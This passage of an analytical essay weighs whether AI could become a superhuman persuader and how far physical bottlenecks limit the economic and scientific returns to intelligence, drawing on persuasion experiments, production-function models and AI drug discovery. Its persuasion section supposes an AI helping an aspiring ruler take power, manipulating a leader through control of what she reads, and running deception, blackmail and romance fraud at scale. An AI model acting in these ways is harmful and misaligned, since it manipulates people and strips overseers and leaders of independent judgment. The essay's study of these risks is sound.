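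Heninger and Johnson suggest that unpredictability might protect people too. If chaos in the brain makes some behaviour impossible to predict, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over someone. But a persuader can watch how a person responds and adjust. A campaign also doesn't need to predict individuals, because it wins by changing the total number of votes. Unpredictability therefore protects a person from years of control better than it protects an election from a one-point shift.

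### The case for it

People who expect superhuman persuasion often point first to tailoring. A human politician gives the same speech to thousands of people, and so has to be vague or offend some of them. An AI could talk to each voter privately and emphasise whatever that voter already believed. The 2025 experiment found only small benefits from tailoring, but its models had at most a short profile of each person, and an AI that had read years of someone's messages might do better.

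An AI might also exploit inconsistencies in what people want. A person may reject a policy when it is described as a new tax but accept it when it is described as the end of an unfair exemption. An AI that could predict which description would work on each person could change people's choices without telling them anything new. In an election, though, an opponent will usually supply the other description. Kalla and Broockman cite research showing that hearing both sides limits and often eliminates such effects.

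Another argument is that Lenin and Hitler gained enormous power from unpromising beginnings, so a sufficiently capable AI should be able to do the same, perhaps by advising an ambitious human. Both men needed a crisis, but an AI could wait for one. It could also support many people and concentrate on those who made progress. If each of 100 candidates had an independent 1% chance of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%.

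In reality, the chances would not be independent, because a government that caught one conspirator would look for others. Lenin and Hitler also relied on armed followers, so their careers don't show what persuasion can achieve without force.

Most people resist any given religious founder or cult leader, but perhaps most would follow some leader if they met the right one. If so, an AI that could imitate the most suitable persuader for each person would be more persuasive than any single human, even if it did no better with each person than that persuader would. Nobody has measured how many people would be susceptible.

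### How much a small edge could do

An AI only slightly better than human persuaders might still change the result of an election if it could talk to enough people. Suppose that ten million people vote and a candidate is losing by 50,000 votes. She would win if 25,001 of her opponent's voters switched to her. If 5 in every 100 conversations changed a vote, she would need about 500,000 conversations. But if all ten million voters saw an ad for her chatbot and 0.9% responded, she would get only about 90,000. Her opponent could also use the same AI, and then she might gain nothing.

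A persuader could instead target a few powerful people, such as a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company. This would largely solve the problem of getting attention, because such people may already ask an AI for advice. Human advisers with their own agendas have always had some influence over leaders, who can protect themselves by consulting several people who disagree. That protection would weaken if a leader relied on one AI to summarise her documents, assess her other advisers and explain decisions too complicated for her to check. The AI's influence would then come mostly from her trust and its control over what she read, so it might rarely need to win an argument.

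### What counts as persuasion

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Some people include only argument and conversation, while others include deception, bribery, blackmail and even drugs. Someone may doubt that an AI could talk a stranger into giving up his savings but believe that it could trick him out of them.

Greater intelligence would also help with some of these methods more than others. A bribe works largely because of the money, so an agent with no money gains little from being clever. Blackmail requires a secret, which an AI might find by reading millions of stolen emails. Deception depends on what the victim can check, so an AI that convincingly impersonates someone may succeed once but fail if the victim telephones that person.

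People also disagree about what "superhuman" means. Sceptics sometimes argue against the possibility of an AI that could persuade anyone of anything, but very few people claim that such an AI is possible. In a weaker sense, an AI would be superhuman if it were slightly better than the best human at every kind of conversation. Current models already outperform expert persuaders in ordinary text chats, although their effect mostly fades within months.

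### Acting against one's own interest

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the narrower prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". An AI that was better at changing opinions about the state pension age would not refute this, because people give up nothing by changing their minds about it.

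Critics say earlier tests of AI persuasion required too little of people. Some only measured whether people believed a claim, while others measured whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. The same objection applies to a later experiment in which AI raised more for charity than professional fundraisers.

AI can get people to do things that take little effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, AI models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing meant going to another website and giving a name and email address. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7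 in the second.

The AI mostly got people who already supported the cause to act on their views by signing, and had less success with opponents. The experiments also had no human persuaders for comparison, so they can't test the prediction directly.

The results give a reason to be careful about inferring behaviour from opinions. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, concentrating on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. The correlation between the two effects across the eight strategies was only 0.18, but with so few strategies the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

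The experiments with elite debaters suggest that human persuaders have not reached the limit in changing people's opinions, though AI's lead disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, and they would need to decide whether slow typing is one of them.

Patience could matter a great deal in practice. Some fraudsters spend months pretending to love a victim before asking for money. An AI could do this for months with thousands of people at once, even if its messages were no better than a human fraudster's. Whether that would refute the prediction depends on whether "outperform" refers to success per victim or the total number of victims.

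A fair test would compare AI with experts at this kind of persuasion, such as reformed con artists. Participants would need to risk something that mattered to them, like a week's wages, on a choice they would later regret. Researchers could refund the money afterwards, but participants who expected a refund would not be acting against their own interest, and deceiving them about it would be hard to justify to an ethics committee.

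## What extra intelligence is worth when equipment and people are scarce

A campaign with a brilliant chatbot still has to buy voters' attention, and physicists with a perfect analysis program still need collisions to analyse. In such cases, economists ask how much output rises when a firm adds one unit of an input and keeps the others the same. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), proposed asking the same question about intelligence. He compares this to an air force that has too few planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots.

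Amodei guesses that five things limit what a very intelligent agent can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
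- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and governments.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He expects these limits to be strict at first, and all but the physical laws to loosen as intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". An AI might invent a cell test that replaces a slow animal experiment, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or find ways to make clinical trials less bureaucratic.

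For biology, he predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few people often make several of them, which he takes as a sign of skill. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

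This evidence is suggestive but has other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money and better equipment for the next. A list of successes also leaves out the ideas that looked just as promising and failed, so the right idea seems more obvious than it was.

Amodei is much more doubtful about getting 100 years of progress in one year. Experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat and revise them before they learn enough. Running a thousand projects side by side increases total progress, but each project still has to run its own experiments in sequence.

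### A production function with two inputs

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a 2025 Brookings working paper by the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu, turned a similar idea into an economic model. Kording's blog post *Intelligence saturation* gives the example of a baseball player. The player's brain does impressive calculations, but his arm can move only so fast, so even an infinitely clever player would miss some balls.

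Their model divides the economy into a physical sector, which needs bodies and machines, and an intelligence sector, whose work people or computers can do remotely. If *P* and *I* are the outputs of these sectors, total output is

*Y* = [*w* × *P*^*r* + (1 − *w*) × *I*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

where *w* is the weight of the physical sector. The number *r* determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *r*), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical inputs, a firm that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ% more intelligence per unit of physical input. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

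Suppose that the weights are equal and that *P* stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

*Y* = 2*I*/(1 + *I*)

Raising *I* from 1 to 100 raises output from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of intelligence can raise it above 2. With an elasticity of 2, the same hundredfold increase raises output to about 30, and output has no upper limit.

| Intelligence (*I*) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.9 | Output if σ = 2 |
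|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the middle column shows that at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that output is still growing strongly after intelligence has increased ten-thousandfold. Knowing that the inputs are complements is therefore not enough to tell how far extra intelligence can raise output.

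### What the saturation result depends on

Kording and Marinescu conclude that the marginal returns to intelligence fall towards zero if physical inputs stay the same, however fast AI improves. They expect AI to change the economy greatly, but within limits. They also find that automation could raise wages at first and then lower them as people who lose intelligence work move into physical jobs. The complementarity between intelligence and physical work would limit growth but protect these workers, because the economy would still need what they produce.

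Their main simulation uses an elasticity of 0.6 between physical and intelligence work. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so they used an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligence input. The match is loose, since many factory workers do manual work and a company's capital includes its computers.

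The physical sector's weight matters as much as the elasticity. They set this weight, *w*, to 0.2 to illustrate the rise and fall in wages. If both inputs start at 1, an elasticity of 0.6 caps output at *w*^(−1.5), which is about 11 times its starting level, compared with 2.8 times if the sectors had equal weights. An elevenfold increase would be enormous, even though output eventually saturates.

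They also cite historical evidence. Research productivity has been falling by 8% to 10% a year, information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak, and American workers surveyed in 2024 reported that AI saved them about 1.4% of their time overall. These facts fit their model, but research productivity might be falling because ideas are getting harder to find, and the workers were using much weaker AI than today's. They also rely on the plateau in test scores among top Swedish earners, which researchers did not find in Finland or Norway.

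### Tasks that AI does not speed up

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones applies similar mathematics to research. He treats a project as a large set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The slowest tasks hold back the rest, and in his main example the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

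Jones starts with a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and the rest on people. If the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by a factor of 2.25. Removing the delays from machine tasks speeds it up by a factor of 1.5. The laboratory can then spend its machine budget on people instead, which increases the human work by half and speeds up research by another factor of 1.5.

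The second part depends on laboratories being able to hire more researchers at the same wage. Jones thinks this is a reasonable starting point because research is only about 3% of the economy. But if every laboratory tried to hire at once and the supply of researchers were fixed, only the first factor of 1.5 would remain.

If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the rest need things like microscopes and buildings, infinite intelligence speeds up research by a factor of just 1.44. But if annual productivity growth rose by the same factor, from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 47 times their starting level instead of about 15 times.

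Widening the range of tasks AI can do brings much larger gains. If people still do a fraction *q* of their current tasks, and machines are infinitely good at the rest, the speed-up is 1/(2*q*/3)².

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

To speed research up tenfold, AI would have to take over at least slightly more than half of the human tasks, however brilliant it was. If it took over 80% of them, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. Jones therefore thinks that taking over more tasks matters more than doing a few of them brilliantly.

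He supports the low elasticity with an example from his own field. His computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the elasticity for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, typically at about 0.5. But they compared teams of people with different abilities, so their estimate may not apply when a machine replaces one of the people.

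A different assumption about the elasticity leads to a very different forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes research effort proportional to cognitive labour raised to the power 0.7, which implies an elasticity of 1. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour then raises research effort 25-fold, and research effort can keep growing without limit as cognitive labour grows. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of American research spending, and is close to the two-thirds that Jones uses. With an elasticity of 0.5 and other inputs fixed, the same hundredfold increase would raise research effort only 3.3-fold.

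Better measurement could in principle settle this, but it is difficult even for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how well researchers' thinking can replace computing power at AI companies. One model suggested that the two were strong substitutes. Another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, put the elasticity of substitution close to zero, which would mean that thinking can barely replace computing power.

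### Drug discovery and drug trials

AI has sped up one stage of drug development but barely changed the next. The best-known example is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule. Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026) reports that the company had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, when conventional methods would have taken three to four years. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* reports that the company needed to test only 78 molecules, and that the drug was ready for human trials in under two years instead of the usual four to five.

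Drugs then go through three phases of human trials, which together take years. A small first phase mainly checks safety, and the later ones also test whether the drug works. Rentosertib has completed a second-phase trial with 71 patients. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising, but the trial was so small that a larger one could easily give a different result.

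If a conventional drug takes four and a half years to reach human trials and another seven to get through them, cutting the time before trials to two years shortens the whole process by 22%. Even if a machine designed the drug instantly, the trials would still take seven years.

As of February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug discovered by AI, according to Singh. One of the most advanced candidates is an asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines, which is in phase 3, according to BioWorld's *Changing US FDA trial default a global matter* (2026). BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* (2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a human trial.

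### What better prediction could save

Most of the money spent on human trials goes to drugs that never reach patients. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (October 2026) reports that the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials and that regulators approve around 12% of candidates, a rate that has changed little in decades.

Suppose that 100 drug candidates each cost the same to test, and 12 of them work. A program that rejected half of the 88 failures, but also two of the good drugs, would leave 54 candidates, 10 of which work. The company would then pay for 5.4 trials per successful drug instead of 8.3, a saving of about a third. Faster discovery could supply other candidates to replace the two lost drugs. The real saving would be smaller, because many drugs fail in the early, cheaper phases. The successful drugs would still take as long to test as before.

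There is some evidence that AI can predict the results of clinical trials. In July, BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several major trials before the results were known, and it has been right about five of the six reported so far. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 11% of the time, so this is a weak test. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026) reports that 45% of drugs from small companies built around AI advance from the second phase, compared with 29% across the industry. If success rates in the other phases stayed the same, this would raise overall approvals from 12% to about 19%. But the data are limited, and these companies may have chosen easier diseases.

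Better drugs could also make the trials themselves shorter. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a huge number of patients to detect the benefit. A standard rule of thumb for the number of patients in each of two groups is

*n* ≈ 16/*d*²

where *d* is the drug's benefit divided by the standard deviation between patients. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group. A drug four times as effective needs only 25.

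Safety tests don't shrink in the same way. To be 95% confident that a side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers need to see about 3,000 patients without a case. A drug meant to prevent dementia over ten years also takes about ten years to test, unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei expects AI to help find such signs for ageing, but researchers would first have to check them against what later happens to patients.

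Regulators can shorten the process without new science. The FDA has decided that one good trial will normally be enough to approve a new drug. BioWorld cautions that this may help less than the agency expects, because foreign regulators and insurers may still want more evidence.

### Whether intelligence can loosen its own limits

The strongest objection to these models is that they hold fixed the things a more intelligent agent would try to change. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in intelligence gave an output of 1.98. If the agent also invented equipment that let each laboratory run ten times as many experiments, *P* would rise to 10, which would raise the ceiling on output tenfold without changing the elasticity. Output would then be about 18.

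Intelligence could also turn physical tasks into computing tasks. An accurate simulation of the liver would replace some animal experiments, which in effect raises the elasticity. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology might do this, and say that people who expect explosive growth from AI need to assume something similar. A reader of Kording's blog suggested that robots are held back mainly by poor control software. If so, better AI would speed up the physical sector too.

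*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a related idea into a model of AI research, in which better technology gets more work out of each computer and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. In Jones's formula, halving that share quadruples the maximum speed-up, so the maximum would keep rising if AI kept halving the share.

How quickly this could happen is uncertain, because new equipment needs many of the same scarce inputs. A computer can search for a better gravitational-wave detector design, but people still have to build the detector. Past inventions also set a mixed precedent. Amodei notes that the cost of reading and writing DNA has fallen by several orders of magnitude in recent decades, but Kording and Marinescu cite work showing that medical research productivity has been declining since at least the 1980s. Even such a large improvement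 in one tool did not reverse the decline, though productivity might have fallen further without it.

An agent could also save time by choosing better experiments. If a project needs 20 experiments in a row, each lasting six months, it takes ten years. A scientist who chose better experiments and needed only five would finish in two and a half years. Returns to intelligence would be high up to that point, but an even better scientist could save at most two more years, because at least one experiment would remain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that fixed delays of a few years would probably postpone rapid progress but not prevent it.

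### Copies, speed and data

Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that AI could greatly raise productivity even if Chollet is right that individual intelligence has an upper bound and humans are already close to it. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, while a company can run more copies of an AI by building more data centres. His argument doesn't depend on each copy being smarter than a person.

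Copies of an AI system are most useful where the work divides easily. A thousand of them could check a thousand contracts at once, but they could not make a single cell culture grow faster. In Kording and Marinescu's model, extra copies count as more intelligence, so their value saturates as a smarter system's does. Smith replies that AI can also run robots, which would add to the physical input. But robots are getting cheaper much more slowly than AI. Kording and Marinescu cite a fall in the average price of an industrial robot from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in 30 years, while the price of having AI do a given task has recently halved about every six months.

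Smith also thinks some parts of nature follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but simple enough for a machine to use. His main example is language. Linguists spent decades looking for rules that would let a computer write like a person, and then neural networks learned to do it from huge amounts of text. He suggests that economies or turbulent fluids might have similar regularities. AI weather models, which learned from past data, offer some support for this, though they have hardly extended the range of forecasts.
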